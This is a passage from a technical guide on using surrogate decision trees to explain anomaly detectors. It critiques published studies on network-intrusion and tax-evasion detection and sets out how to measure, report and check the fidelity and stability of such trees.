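The transcription omits the units, but sample records in Fraunhofer FKIE's *cse cic ids2018*, a German research institute's guide to the dataset, make it possible to work them out. One connection has 14 outgoing packets, a rate of 3.46 such packets per second and a duration of 4,046,191, so the durations must be in microseconds. The samples also show that the software rounds the down/up ratio down to a whole number, so "at most 0.5" means zero. In plain words, the segment is:

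*Connections that last less than a thousandth of a second, with no gap between packets longer than 0.6 thousandths, in which the receiving machine sends back fewer packets than it gets and no more than 123 bytes in total. They make up 1.104% of the data.*

The day's data contain more than a million connections, so the segment has at least 11,000. The team's drawn trees show the mean score and spread for every node, but the transcription does not give either for this segment, or the share of its connections that the detector flagged. The conditions alone do not identify an attack. One of the sample connections from Fraunhofer FKIE, recorded on another day, has two packets and no reply. It meets all five conditions, but the dataset labels it benign.

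### Two days of denial-of-service attacks

López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues interpret two of their trees in detail, for 15 and 16 February 2018. The attacks on both days were denial-of-service attacks, which try to make a server unavailable to its users. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's official description of the dataset, *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, lists the tools used as GoldenEye and Slowloris on 15 February, and SlowHTTPTest and Hulk on 16 February. Slowloris sends incomplete requests at intervals to keep connections open until the server can accept no more. GoldenEye also holds connections open, and SlowHTTPTest offers several slow attacks of this kind. Hulk instead sends a rapid series of requests, each slightly different.

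The pruned trees have 11 segments for Thursday and 10 for Friday, and use only a handful of the roughly 80 variables. These are the main ones:

| Day | Variable | More anomalous when | The team's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | packets sent to the server (root) | high | more traffic |
| Thursday | mean active time before a pause | high | connections held open |
| Thursday | variation in the size of reply packets | low | repetitive replies to an attack |
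| Thursday | variation in idle time | high | irregular pauses caused by Slowloris |
| Friday | mean gap between packets (root) | low | bursts from Hulk |
| Friday | variation in the size of sent packets | low | repetitive packets from either tool |
| Friday | mean gap between sent packets | high | slow attacks by SlowHTTPTest |
| Friday | header bytes in the replies | high | header manipulation by SlowHTTPTest |

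Some of this is convincing. For example, an attack that holds connections open should produce long active times. Other parts depend on a misunderstanding of the variables. López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues suggest that idle time varies more during an attack because normal and Slowloris connections occur at the same time. But the software computes the variation within each connection, so other connections cannot increase it.

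The variable at the root of Friday's tree has a similar problem. The official description, which the team adopts, defines it as the average time between two connections ("flows"). But in the Fraunhofer FKIE sample, the value for a connection with 21 packets is exactly its duration divided by 20, so the variable measures the gaps between packets within one connection. Hulk may well produce short gaps there too, but a rapid series of separate connections would not lower the value by itself.

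The interpretation of the header bytes is almost certainly wrong. SlowHTTPTest manipulates the headers of web requests, whereas the variable counts the bytes in the headers of network packets. In the sample records, these come to about 20 bytes per packet for ordinary web connections, so a high total mostly means that the server sent many packets. The attack may also have failed. *NetSentry* (2022), a study of attack detection that uses the same dataset, reports that its SlowHTTPTest traffic contains only SYN and RST packets, which request a connection and abort it. If so, the tool never sent a web request. Low variation in packet size would still fit this traffic, but because the packets would all be empty, not because of the attack methods that the team describes.

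The dataset has other known faults. Fraunhofer FKIE lists errors in the variables, the labels and the way the attacks were run, and mentions artefacts that make detection artificially easy. It cites *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) for details.

López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues interpreted the trees themselves and knew which attacks to look for. They did not test whether network staff could use the trees, although they write that only experienced users can give valuable feedback on usefulness. They also credit the algorithm with recognising the type of attack, but the tree predicts only anomaly scores, and the names of the attacks came from the schedule. Thursday's tree is also the 2018 tree that described none of the most extreme connections as anomalous.

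### Interpretations by authors and by users

Li and colleagues also match explanations to known attacks, using their rules for normal traffic. They extracted the rules from a one-class support vector machine and listed the bounds that four types of attack violated. The denial-of-service case came up earlier. These are the other three, with sizes in bytes:

| Attack | Variable | Normal range in the segment | Value in the attack |
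|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | packets per connection | above 120 | 1 |
| Scanning | variance of packet sizes | above 2,355.20 | 0 |
| SQL injection | mean size of reply packets | at most 415.58 | 435.80 |
| SQL injection | duration | above 1.64 | 0.37 |
| Backdoor | largest packet | above 275.28 | 48 |
| Backdoor | smallest packet | above 49.41 | 40 |

A column headed "human understanding" gives reasons why the values make sense. A scanner sends the same small packet to one port after another and gets no reply from closed ports, which would explain the single packet and zero variance. A backdoor sends tiny messages to keep its connection alive. An SQL injection makes a website's database return extra data, usually over a short connection. The low duration fits this well, but the replies were only 5% larger than the limit, so their size is weak evidence.

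As in the denial-of-service case, these interpretations are Li and colleagues' own, and they warn in a footnote that the interpretations may be subjective. They say the analyst should send the violated rules and the raw record to a security expert, who identifies the attack and says which of its properties matter. If the expert's view differed greatly from the rules, that would be a reason to distrust the detector. Li and colleagues think a trial with enough experts would be the best test of trust in a detector, but difficult to organise.

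Di Castro and Bertini (2019), in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, ran a small user test of a surrogate tree. Their tool draws the tree next to a table with one row per leaf and one column per variable. Each cell shows the merged range of values the leaf permits for that variable. The row also shows the leaf's size, its mix of classes and its fidelity to the black box.

The five participants were aged 25 to 35 and had extensive experience in machine learning. They first practised on a small dataset about iris flowers and correctly answered every question about reading the rules. They then described a model of credit risk, a much harder task, and answered three questions that tested whether they could state the rules and judge their fidelity. Two of them spent almost an hour on it and drew many conclusions about the model, and one noticed many outliers.

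Di Castro and Bertini call the study preliminary. It had no comparison group, they report no scores for the second part, and the black boxes were classifiers, not anomaly detectors. The results suggest that trained people can read such a table, but they do not show that an auditor would make better decisions with it. The hour is also a reason for concern about tree size. For the credit data, even trees limited to six levels had at least 101 nodes, and so at least 51 segments.

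### Conditions and causes

For the ten flagged payments, whose path is "foreign, by night", the data support only the time of day as a reason why the detector flagged them. Foreign payments score 0.40 by day and 0.90 by night, but there are no domestic payments at night to test whether country matters too. "Foreign" is in the path because splitting on country was the best way to divide the normal payments.

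The comparison for night is conclusive only because the example has no other variables. In real data, night payments might also be larger or go to newer recipients. In that case, the analyst can change one value at a time in some flagged records and rerun the detector, as long as the altered records remain realistic.

Even a condition that does affect the score may only reflect an accident in how the data was produced. The University of Sannio's *Behind the scenes* describes an example from the preparation of another attack dataset, USB-IDS-TC. The attack tool SlowHTTPTest identifies itself to the server with text picked from a list. The list was missing some commas, so two entries ran together into one very long text. This made the first packet of each connection unusually long and the attack easy to recognise. The team corrected the list, but a tree built before then might have included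 a condition on packet length that was accurate for the original data and failed after the correction.

Li and colleagues give the example of a detector that recognises denial-of-service attacks by their network address because all the attacks in its training data came from one machine. This is a realistic concern, because the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 schedule lists a single source address for each of the four attacks on Thursday and Friday. An expert would notice if a tree split on the address, but could more easily mistake an artefact in packet length for a real property of the attack.

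### Variables that are missing from the tree

A variable that does not appear in the tree may still matter to the detector. Suppose the bank's data also recorded whether the customer's branch was closed, and the branch was closed for exactly the ten night payments. Splitting by either variable would give the same result, so the software would choose one arbitrarily. The tree might show only "night" even if the detector used only the branch variable.

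This problem affects *Tax Evasion Risk Management Using a Hybrid Unsupervised Outlier Detection Method*, a 2021 study of Serbian firms by Savić, Atanasijević and colleagues. They trained an autoencoder on firms whose tax and social contributions averaged more than 30% of the income they paid out, which they considered a sign of normal behaviour. The autoencoder then flagged any other firm it reconstructed worse than every training firm. It flagged 155 of 159,744 firms with fewer than ten employees, and 137 of 18,611 larger ones.

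To explain the flags, the team fitted a decision tree with unlimited depth to each group. Both trees reproduced every flag, but only on their training data, where such a tree will nearly always succeed. The paper lists the variables with the highest importance but does not print the trees. A variable's importance is the share of the tree's total reduction in impurity that comes from splits on that variable.

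Of the 224 variables, 221 are monthly versions of 17 quantities over 13 months. For the small firms, the most important variable was the average salary in April 2016, with an importance of 0.155. Savić and colleagues acknowledge that monthly versions of the same quantity are probably correlated, but suggest that the model picked out particular months because payments were irregular then. That is possible, but if a firm's average salary hardly changes from April to May, April may have given only a slightly better split than May.

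Summing each variable's importance over the months changes the ranking. A variable that compares ordinary salaries with very high ones appears four times in the top ten, with a combined importance of 0.277. The team included it because social contributions are capped, so a firm can declare a few very high salaries, pay relatively little in contributions on them and use the money to pay undeclared workers in cash. The tree supports the team's tax theory better than the top of the list suggests, although nobody checked whether the flagged firms had evaded tax.

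To find such substitutes, an analyst can list the runners-up for each important split, for example all variables that would have reduced the variance by at least 95% as much. Another check is to remove the chosen variable and fit the tree again. If the new tree is about as accurate, the data do not show which variable the detector relied on. (Small changes in the data can also swap one correlated variable for another.)

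Importance also does not show whether high or low values of a feature are anomalous. Savić and colleagues conclude from the presence of "limited liability company" in the top ten that small firms of this type are more likely to be outliers than other small firms, but the importance would be the same if they were less likely. Importance also does not show how many firms a split applies to, and the split on this feature may apply only to a small group deep in the tree.

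Importance also measures how much a variable helps to predict the target, which may not be what the reader cares about. In the full tree for the payments, country has an importance of 0.91 and night only 0.09, although the detector flags exactly the payments made at night.

### Exact cut-offs

The cut-offs shown in a tree are usually more precise than the data justify. In the earlier example of shop and rent payments, the tree split at €380, but any cut-off between €60 and €700 would have divided the data the same way, and the detector's behaviour did not change at €380. A description of the tree could refer to "the gap between €60 and €700" instead.

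The printed EADMNC path gives the limit on the mean gap between packets as 13,729.499 microseconds, which is far more precise than the method's bins allow. The bins are so coarse that the range between two neighbouring cut-offs probably holds more than twice as many connections as the whole segment. The limit of 940 microseconds on duration is therefore better described as "less than about a millisecond", since it does not mean that the detector treats 939 and 941 differently.

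After rounding a cut-off, the analyst should recompute the segment's four figures, because a small change can move many records if their values are close together near the cut-off. If the exact position matters, as when the bank wants to turn the condition into a rule, it is better to query the detector on either side of the cut-off.

### Mixed segments

A segment counts as anomalous if its mean score passes the threshold, but this does not mean that the detector flagged every record in it. Suppose the bank recorded only whether a payment was made after 18:00, and 30 of the foreign daytime payments fell between then and nightfall. The segment "foreign, after 18:00" would contain these 30 payments, with a score of 0.40, and the ten night payments, with a score of 0.90. Its mean would be

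(30 · 0.40 + 10 · 0.90) / 40 = 0.525.

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the tree would label the whole segment anomalous, although the detector flagged only a quarter of its records. The standard deviation of about 0.22 is a sign of a problem, and the share of flagged records shows what the problem is.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and overlook a segment where anomalies are concentrated. In the tree with one split, the foreign segment counts as normal, but 2% of its records are flagged, twice the overall rate. An analyst who looked only at the predicted scores would miss this.

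Describing a mixed segment as "one in four flagged" is safer than calling it "anomalous". An investigator with time to review ten payments should start with the ten that the detector flagged, rather than ten chosen at random from the segment.

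## Measuring how faithful the tree is

A mixed segment suggests that the tree and the detector give different results for some records. To find out how often this happens, and for which records, the analyst runs both on the same data and compares their outputs, which requires no true labels. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, cites 34 studies that evaluate surrogates this way. The choice of measure matters a great deal when anomalies are rare, because a tree can score very well on several common measures and still miss every record the detector flags.

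### The measures

The analyst should calculate every measure on held-out records, since a large enough tree can memorise its training data. Published comparisons sometimes mix training and held-out results. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) compares four surrogates for a language model that grades essays. The results for three of them are from the essays used to fit them, while those for the fourth are from a held-out 20%, so the four results are not equally good estimates of performance on new essays.

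These are the main measures:

- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the detector's score and the tree's prediction. Its square root, RMSE, is in the same units as the score.
- R² is 1 − MSE / (variance of the detector's scores on the same records). It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a tree that does no better than predicting the mean score every time. On held-out records it can be negative.
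- Agreement is the share of records that the tree and the detector both label normal or both label anomalous.
- Flagged-record recall is the share of the detector's flagged records that the tree places in an anomalous segment. Flagged-record precision is the share of records in the tree's anomalous segments that the detector flagged.
- Rank correlation measures whether the tree and the detector put the records in a similar order. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.
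- Per-leaf fidelity is the agreement within one segment. *ReasonX* defines it as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same prediction as the leaf.

Suppose the bank sets aside another 1,000 payments with the same make-up as those used for training. The table compares five trees on these payments, applying the detector's threshold of 0.5 to the trees' predictions too. The fourth tree is from the earlier example in which the bank recorded only whether a payment was made after 18:00.

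| Tree | R² | Rank correlation | Agreement | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0 | undefined | 99% | undefined | 0 of 10 |
| Country only | 0.907 | 0.995 | 99% | undefined | 0 of 10 |
| Night only | 0.159 | 0.198 | 100% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Country, then after 18:00 | 0.929 | 0.986 | 97% | 10 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Country, then night | 1 | 1 | 100% | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

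The tree that splits only by country has an R² of 0.907, a nearly perfect rank correlation and 99% agreement, but a tree without any splits has the same agreement. The country tree has no anomalous segment, so it misses all ten flagged payments and its precision is undefined.

The tree that splits only by night reproduces every flag but explains just 16% of the variance, because it gives domestic and foreign daytime payments the same prediction. R² and rank correlation measure how well a tree follows the scores of all records, 99% of which are normal. The country tree is better for understanding how the detector ranks ordinary payments, while the night tree is better for understanding what it flags.

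Agreement is the least useful measure here. The tree with the lowest agreement in the table finds all ten flagged payments, but it scores low because it also labels 30 unflagged ones anomalous. An analyst who chose trees by agreement would prefer a tree with no splits.

Per-leaf fidelity locates the problem in that tree. Its segment "foreign, after 18:00" has a fidelity of 25%, while the other two have 100%. Per-leaf fidelity is less helpful for the country tree, whose foreign segment has a fidelity of 98% even though it contains every payment that the tree misses. Each segment's number of flagged records should therefore appear next to its fidelity.

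Precision and recall also depend on the cut-off the analyst applies to the tree. A leaf predicts the average of the scores in it, which is lower than the highest of them, so a lower cut-off than the detector's may be reasonable. With a cut-off of 0.41, the country tree would flag all 500 foreign payments. Recall would rise to 100% but precision would fall to 2%, so neither figure means much without the other. The analyst can avoid choosing a cut-off by calculating ROC-AUC with the detector's flags in place of true labels. The country tree's ROC-AUC is 0.75, halfway between 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

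### Where the error falls

The overall MSE is a weighted average of the errors in any groups into which the analyst divides the records:

MSE = Σ (group's share of the records) · (MSE within the group).

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) uses this formula to show how a low overall error can hide a large local one. For the country tree, the domestic payments contribute nothing to the squared error, the foreign daytime payments contribute 0.49 · 0.0001, and the night payments contribute 0.01 · 0.2401. The night payments therefore cause 98% of the total squared error although they are 1% of the records. Their RMSE is 0.49, ten times the overall RMSE of 0.049.

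Burger found a milder version of this in an experiment with local surrogates. The black box was a small neural network that separated two classes of artificial data. For each of 50 points near the network's decision boundary, Burger fitted a logistic model to the network's outputs on randomly generated neighbours and tested the model on further neighbours. Only 4.3% of the test records were close to the point being explained. The mean squared error was 0.109 on those records and 0.054 overall.

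The same study defines a score called Target-Model Skill, which is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's error to the error of a reference prediction. If the reference is a constant, the formula has the same form as R². The surrogates scored 0.74 overall but only 0.26 near the points they were meant to explain. The analyst can choose a more demanding reference. For example, a bank that already describes its detector with one informal rule, such as "it flags large foreign payments", could use that rule's predictions as the reference to check whether the tree improves on it.

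### Small errors and missing anomalies in EADMNC

The country tree is invented, but López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues report the MSE of actual EADMNC trees on 19 data sets. They also report coverage, the share of the 400 most anomalous records that end up in a segment with an anomalous predicted score. The table adds the RMSE as a share of the range of possible scores, which runs from 0 to the level at which the method clips them.

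| Data set | MSE | Top of score range | RMSE as share of range | Coverage | Detector's ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS-2018-Thursday | 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.046 | 7% | 0% | 0.829 |
| IDS-2018-Friday | 0.0027 | 0.615 | 8% | 100% | 0.938 |
| IDS-2012 | 1.03 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.051 | 6% | 0% | 0.919 |
| German Credit | 0.0048 | 0.305 | 23% | 0% | 0.620 |
| KDD99, 10% sample | 4.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.033 | 6% | 55% | 0.966 |
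| KDD99, email connections | 6.44 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.018 | 4% | 64% | 0.980 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.0330 | 0.479 | 38% | 100% | 0.792 |
| Abalone 9 | 0.0050 | 0.318 | 22% | 100% | 0.588 |
| Synthetic, 32 abnormal variables | 0.0004 | 0.105 | 19% | 50% | 1.000 |

Thursday's tree has an error of 1.14 × 10⁻⁵. Friday's is about 240 times as large, mostly because Friday's scores span a wider range. Relative to those ranges, the two trees are about equally accurate, with errors of 7% for Thursday and 8% for Friday. Yet Friday's tree covered all of the top anomalies, while Thursday's covered none.

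Relative error does not predict coverage on the other data sets either. Arrhythmia has the largest relative error of all 19 and full coverage, while IDS-2012 has one of the smaller errors and no coverage. (The table over-represents the failures, because most of the 19 trees had full coverage.)

The zeros probably occur because the extreme records share segments with many borderline ones, which pull the mean prediction out of the anomalous range. The same thing happens to the night payments in the country tree. López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues do not discuss the cause. However, their system produces a separate text explanation for such records from the detector's own formulas, so users can still get an explanation of a single connection.

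Coverage does not measure precision, so a tree can have high coverage without being good. A tree that labelled every segment anomalous would have 100% coverage. Coverage also excludes flagged records outside the top 400.

R² would make the errors easier to judge, but calculating it requires the overall variance of the target. The tables in the 2022 paper give only the variance within segments, the MSE and the score range. The tree drawings for IDS-2018-Thursday and IDS-2018-Friday also give the overall variance, at the root node. The score range is a poor substitute for the variance because even a constant prediction has a small error relative to the range when almost all records have the same clipped value.

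If the target was a clipped rank, as seems most likely, the formula given earlier for the variance of clipped ranks gives a rough R² for the other data sets. It is about 0.76 for IDS-2012, where coverage was zero, and about −0.4 for Arrhythmia, where coverage was full. Either the assumption fails for Arrhythmia or that tree predicts the target worse than a constant would. The paper also doesn't say whether the errors come from the 30% of records held out for testing. These estimates are too uncertain to quote as results, but they give no reason to think that a high R² ensures coverage.

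### How the test mix changes agreement

Agreement depends on how many flagged records are in the test data. If π is the share of records that the detector flags, then

agreement = π · recall + (1 − π) · specificity,

where specificity is the share of unflagged records that the tree also leaves unflagged. A tree that flags nothing has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its agreement is simply 1 − π.

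Li and colleagues included such a tree among the methods they compared with their own rules for normal traffic. They trained it on normal records alone to imitate the scores of an isolation forest. On all three sets of network traffic, it labelled every connection as normal, including the attacks. Its agreement with the isolation forest was 36.0% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 12.6% on CIC-IDS2017 and 6.7% on TON-IoT. The tree was equally useless each time, and the figures differ only because the test data changed. On a data set where the detector flags 1% of the records, the same tree would agree with the detector on about 99% of them.

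This affects competent trees too. The next table shows a hypothetical tree that correctly identifies 95% of the flagged records and 98% of the unflagged ones.

| Share flagged by the detector | Agreement | Precision | F1 | Balanced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 95.2% | 99.8% | 0.97 | 96.5% |
| 20% | 97.4% | 92.2% | 0.94 | 96.5% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 32.4% | 0.48 | 96.5% |

As flagged records become rarer, agreement rises slightly but precision falls sharply. With 1% of records flagged, two out of three records in the tree's anomalous segments are false alarms. Precision measured on attack-heavy test data therefore can't be assumed to hold for a bank's data.

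Such differences between test sets are common. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada, 2026) examines benchmarks in which the share of anomalies ranges from 0.19% to 90%. The paper compares detectors with true labels, but the arithmetic is the same when the detector's flags serve as the labels. Random guessing produces an F1 score of about 0.7 when nearly all records are anomalous and less than 0.1 when 5% are. An F1 of 0.5 could therefore be worse than guessing on one data set and much better than guessing on another. ROC-AUC does not change with the share of anomalies, but F1 has the advantage of staying very low for a model that flags almost nothing, whatever that share is.

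Balanced agreement, the last column of the table, is the average of recall and specificity. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) uses it for scorecards that imitate an image classifier. The country tree scores 50% on this measure, the same as a tree without splits, which is a fairer score than 99%. *Unifying VXAI* mentions a similar approach for unbalanced data, which is to report fidelity for each class separately.

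But Hermary and colleagues note that researchers in anomaly detection generally avoid balanced measures because they no longer reflect the proportions found in practice. The bottom row of the table supports this concern, since balanced agreement is 96.5% even though most of the tree's flags are wrong. Reporting recall and precision separately, along with the number of flagged records, avoids both problems.

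When a source gives only the agreement, a reader can still work out the worst possible recall. Even if every disagreement were a missed flag, recall would be at least

1 − (1 − agreement) / π.

If 20% of records are flagged, 99% agreement guarantees a recall of at least 95%. If only 1% are flagged, recall could be zero at the same agreement, and guaranteeing a recall of 90% would require 99.9% agreement.

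### The 99% fidelity in UNAD+

*UNAD+* reports a fidelity above 99% on two data sets of network attacks, CICIDS2017 and NSL-KDD. Fidelity here means agreement with a random forest, the second stage of the system. The first stage has 100 detectors, half isolation forests and half based on local outlier factor. They vote on each connection, with more weight for the more accurate ones. The random forest then learns from connections that the vote labelled correctly.

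About 20% of the connections in CICIDS2017 are attacks. If the random forest flags a similar share, a tree that flagged nothing would agree with it on about 80% of connections, and a tree that agrees on more than 99% must flag at least 95% of the connections the forest flags. That would be a good result, but the paper doesn't state which records the fidelity test used or whether the tree was trained on them.

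A surrogate could get every rare attack wrong without visibly changing its agreement with the detector over a large data set. The random forest's training data contained 59 examples of brute-force attacks on web pages, 13 of cross-site scripting, 8 of infiltration and 1 of SQL injection.

The tree also explains the random forest's final labels, which can differ from the anomaly detectors' vote. On CICIDS2017 the whole system was 99.19% accurate, compared with 86.84% for the vote. The final labels must therefore differ from the vote on at least 12% of the connections, so even a tree that copied them perfectly would disagree with the vote that often. Analysts who want to know why the detectors raised an alarm would need a tree trained on the vote.

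### How many flagged records a test needs

Recall estimated from only ten flagged records is very uncertain. If a tree finds nine of them, its estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 55.5% to 99.7%. If its true recall were 55.5%, the tree would have a 2.5% chance of finding nine or more of the ten. If its true recall were 99.7%, it would have the same chance of finding nine or fewer.

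| Flagged records found | Estimated recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

The first row shows the typical case when an analyst holds out 30% of the 1,000 payments for testing. The test set then has three of the ten flagged payments, leaving only seven for training. Even if the tree found all three, the result would be compatible with a tree that finds only a third of flagged payments in general.

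Balanced measures have the same uncertainty because flagged records determine half the score. Tredowicz and colleagues point out that their tests contained only 64 images that the classifier accepted as a beagle and 56 that it accepted as a school bus. One beagle image changes the balanced score by 0.78 percentage points, and one school bus image changes it by 0.89. With ten flagged payments, one payment would change it by five points.

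More flagged records are usually easy to get for a fidelity test. The test compares the tree with the detector's flags, so nobody has to investigate whether a payment was really fraudulent. The bank can run the detector on later or older payments until it has enough flags. If 1% of payments are flagged, getting 100 flagged payments requires about 10,000 held-out records.

If data are limited, the analyst can use cross-validation instead. The analyst divides the records into, say, five parts, trains a tree on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once. Every flagged record is then used for testing. However, each round produces a different tree, so the result describes the procedure for building trees rather than any single tree.

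The intervals also assume that the flagged records are independent. A single denial-of-service attack can produce thousands of nearly identical connections, and a tree that recognises one will probably recognise them all. In such cases, it is safer to count attacks or episodes instead of records, and to keep all records from one episode on the same side of the train-test split. The loom data contained only three fault episodes, so the table's first row is a better guide than its last to how strong the evidence about new faults is.

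### Which records the figures describe

Burger defines fidelity as agreement with the black box under a specified distribution of inputs. A figure such as "R² = 0.9" is incomplete unless that distribution is given. The next table shows how much R² can change across three months of payments while the detector and the country tree, which predicts 0.10 and 0.41, stay the same. The months differ in the number of night payments, but half of the payments in each month are domestic.

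| Night payments in the test data | R² | Agreement | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 100% | undefined |
| 1% | 0.907 | 99% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.712 | 95% | 0% |

Fidelity scores are highest for the month with no anomalies, so an analyst who tests a tree on a quiet month may conclude that it is almost perfect.

Fidelity can also vary between parts of a population. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network on Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of areas by income, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate's R² with respect to the network was about 0.65 in that range. Outside it, R² was about the same for the highest incomes but only 0.29 for the lowest. An average over all incomes would have hidden this difference. For a bank, the groups to compare might be regions, customer types or payment channels.

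Fidelity also depends on how difficult the records are. *AtomEx* reports a balanced fidelity of about 99% when the images the classifier rejects are chosen at random, which makes most of them easy. When those images came from the five classes most similar to the target, balanced fidelity was 67% for beagles and 85% for school buses. Most payments are similarly easy because their scores are far below the threshold. Agreement is therefore worth calculating separately for records near the threshold, where Weintraub and colleagues found most of their rules' errors.

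Measuring fidelity on computer-generated test records can also mislead. In a second experiment, Burger added random noise to five variables from US census records. About 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Noise that preserved the correlations between the variables did no better. Fidelity on such records may interest someone probing the detector's limits, but it does not show how the tree will perform on real ones.

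A useful description of the tree's evaluation data would be "all payments from March, scored by the version of the detector in use that month, none of them used in training, with 104 flagged out of 10,260". If the analyst has added flagged records to estimate recall more precisely, the description should include this. Calculating agreement and precision then requires the natural share of flagged records.

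### Fidelity to the detector and truth about the data

A tree can be faithful to an inaccurate detector. EADMNC's tree for the Abalone 9 data set covered all of the top anomalies, but the detector's ROC-AUC was only 0.588, not much better than guessing. The tree's paths describe the records that the detector scores as anomalous, which bear little relation to the labelled anomalies. Conversely, on the synthetic data with 32 abnormal variables, the detector separated normal and anomalous records perfectly, but the tree covered only half of the top anomalies.

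López-Riobóo Botana and colleagues recommend checking the detector's accuracy before looking at its explanations. When no true labels exist, an expert can review a sample of flagged records to at least estimate how many of the alarms are justified.

Eshbaugh's study measures how much a surrogate's accuracy in imitating a model can differ from its accuracy in predicting the true values. In another of its experiments, a neural network predicted medical insurance costs with an R² of 0.87. A linear surrogate imitated the network with an R² of 0.92, which most readers would accept as faithful, but it predicted the true costs with an R² of 0.67. A linear model trained directly on the true costs reached 0.78.

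The directly trained model predictably did better, since it was fitted to the quantity on which both models were judged. More importantly, the surrogate missed only a small part of the network's behaviour, but that part included much of what made the network accurate. An organisation should therefore not replace its anomaly detector with the tree just because the R² is high. If it has reliable labels for past fraud and wants rules for finding more, it should train a tree on those labels.

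Matching outputs also do not prove that the tree relies on the same variables as the detector. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether open language models can stand in for closed ones in explanations. It concludes that two models can make the same predictions while giving weight to different parts of the input, and recommends testing a surrogate for the specific kind of analysis it will support. In the earlier example, the customer's branch was closed for exactly the ten night payments, so a tree that splits by "branch closed" scores the same on every fidelity measure in this section as one that splits by "night". Distinguishing the two trees would require new data or changes to individual records.

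### What to report

The following figures are enough for a reader to judge a surrogate tree. The right-hand column fills them in for the country tree.

| Item | Country tree |
|---|---|
| Output imitated, direction and threshold | one detector's score, higher is more anomalous, flagged above 0.5 |
| Evaluation records | 1,000 real held-out payments in their natural mix, 10 flagged |
| RMSE and standard deviation of the scores | 0.049 and 0.163 (R² = 0.907) |
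| RMSE among flagged records | 0.49 |
| Flagged by both, by the detector only, by the tree only, by neither | 0, 10, 0, 990 |
| Recall, with 95% confidence interval | 0% (0% to 31%) |
| Precision | undefined, no anomalous segment |
| Agreement, and agreement of a tree that flags nothing | 99% and 99% |
| Records and flagged records in each segment | domestic 500 and 0, foreign 500 and 10 |
| Detector's accuracy on known cases | unknown |

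The four counts in the fifth row are the most useful, because readers can calculate agreement, precision, recall and F1 from them and adjust the results to a different share of flagged records. Rank correlation among only the flagged records is worth adding if people will use the tree's predictions to decide which records to review first. The order of the other 99% does not affect the review.

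## Checking whether the tree stays the same on new data

Fidelity figures describe only one tree. With a slightly different sample of payments, CART might have grown an equally faithful tree with different conditions, giving readers a different account of the detector. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) defines stability as the degree to which an algorithm's outputs stay consistent when its training data change. A surrogate tree can be unstable in this sense even when the detector hasn't changed.

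### How two splits change places

Suppose the bank also records whether a payment came from a new device, and the detector flags only payments made at night from a new device. The ten flagged payments have both features. Of the other foreign payments, two were made at night from a known device and three by day from a new one. These five score 0.40, like the remaining foreign payments. No domestic payment was made at night or from a new device.

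CART still splits by country first. Within the foreign segment it can then split by night or by device. If the tree stops after that, the two candidates compare as follows:

| | Country, then night | Country, then new device |
|---|---|---|
| Variance removed among foreign payments | 83% | 76% |
| R² | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| Agreement | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Flagged-record recall | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Flagged-record precision | 10 of 12 | 10 of 13 |

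The trees are about equally faithful by any of these measures. But an auditor who reads "foreign, by night" might ask about time zones, while one who reads "foreign, from a new device" might suspect stolen passwords. CART prints only one of these descriptions, and which one it prints depends on two payments out of 1,000. If next month's data have three unflagged payments at night and two from new devices, CART will print the other description.

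The swap also changes the splits below it. With one more level, the night tree splits its 12 payments by device, and the device tree splits its 13 by night. Both trees then isolate the same ten payments and agree on the prediction for every payment. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call this predictive equivalence and point out that such trees still differ in variable importance. Here, night accounts for 83% of the variance removed among foreign payments in the night tree and 24% in the device tree.

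The split by country does not have this problem, because it removes about six times as much variance as either alternative at the root. Candidate splits are more likely to be nearly tied further down the tree, where there are fewer records and where the anomalies in a surrogate tree are often found.

### Approximation Trees

An analyst with access to the detector can label more records before choosing a split. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) does this by adding noise to real records and labeling the results with the black box. At each node, the algorithm tests whether the best split would probably be chosen again on a fresh sample, and draws more records if not.

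Suppose that the best split beats a rival by a gap d on n records. The gap is approximately an average over records, so in large samples it follows a normal distribution with variance σ²/n, where σ² measures how much the gap varies from record to record. A second sample has an error of its own, so the difference between the two gaps has variance 2σ²/n. The probability that the second sample would reverse the order is therefore about

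p = P(Z > d · √n / (σ · √2)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The algorithm calculates p for every rival and adds up the results, which gives an upper bound on the chance that any of them would win. If the total exceeds a tolerance α, the required number of records is

n′ = n · (z_α / z_p)²,

where z_α and z_p are the values that Z exceeds with probability α and p. A cap on n stops the search when two splits are almost impossible to distinguish.

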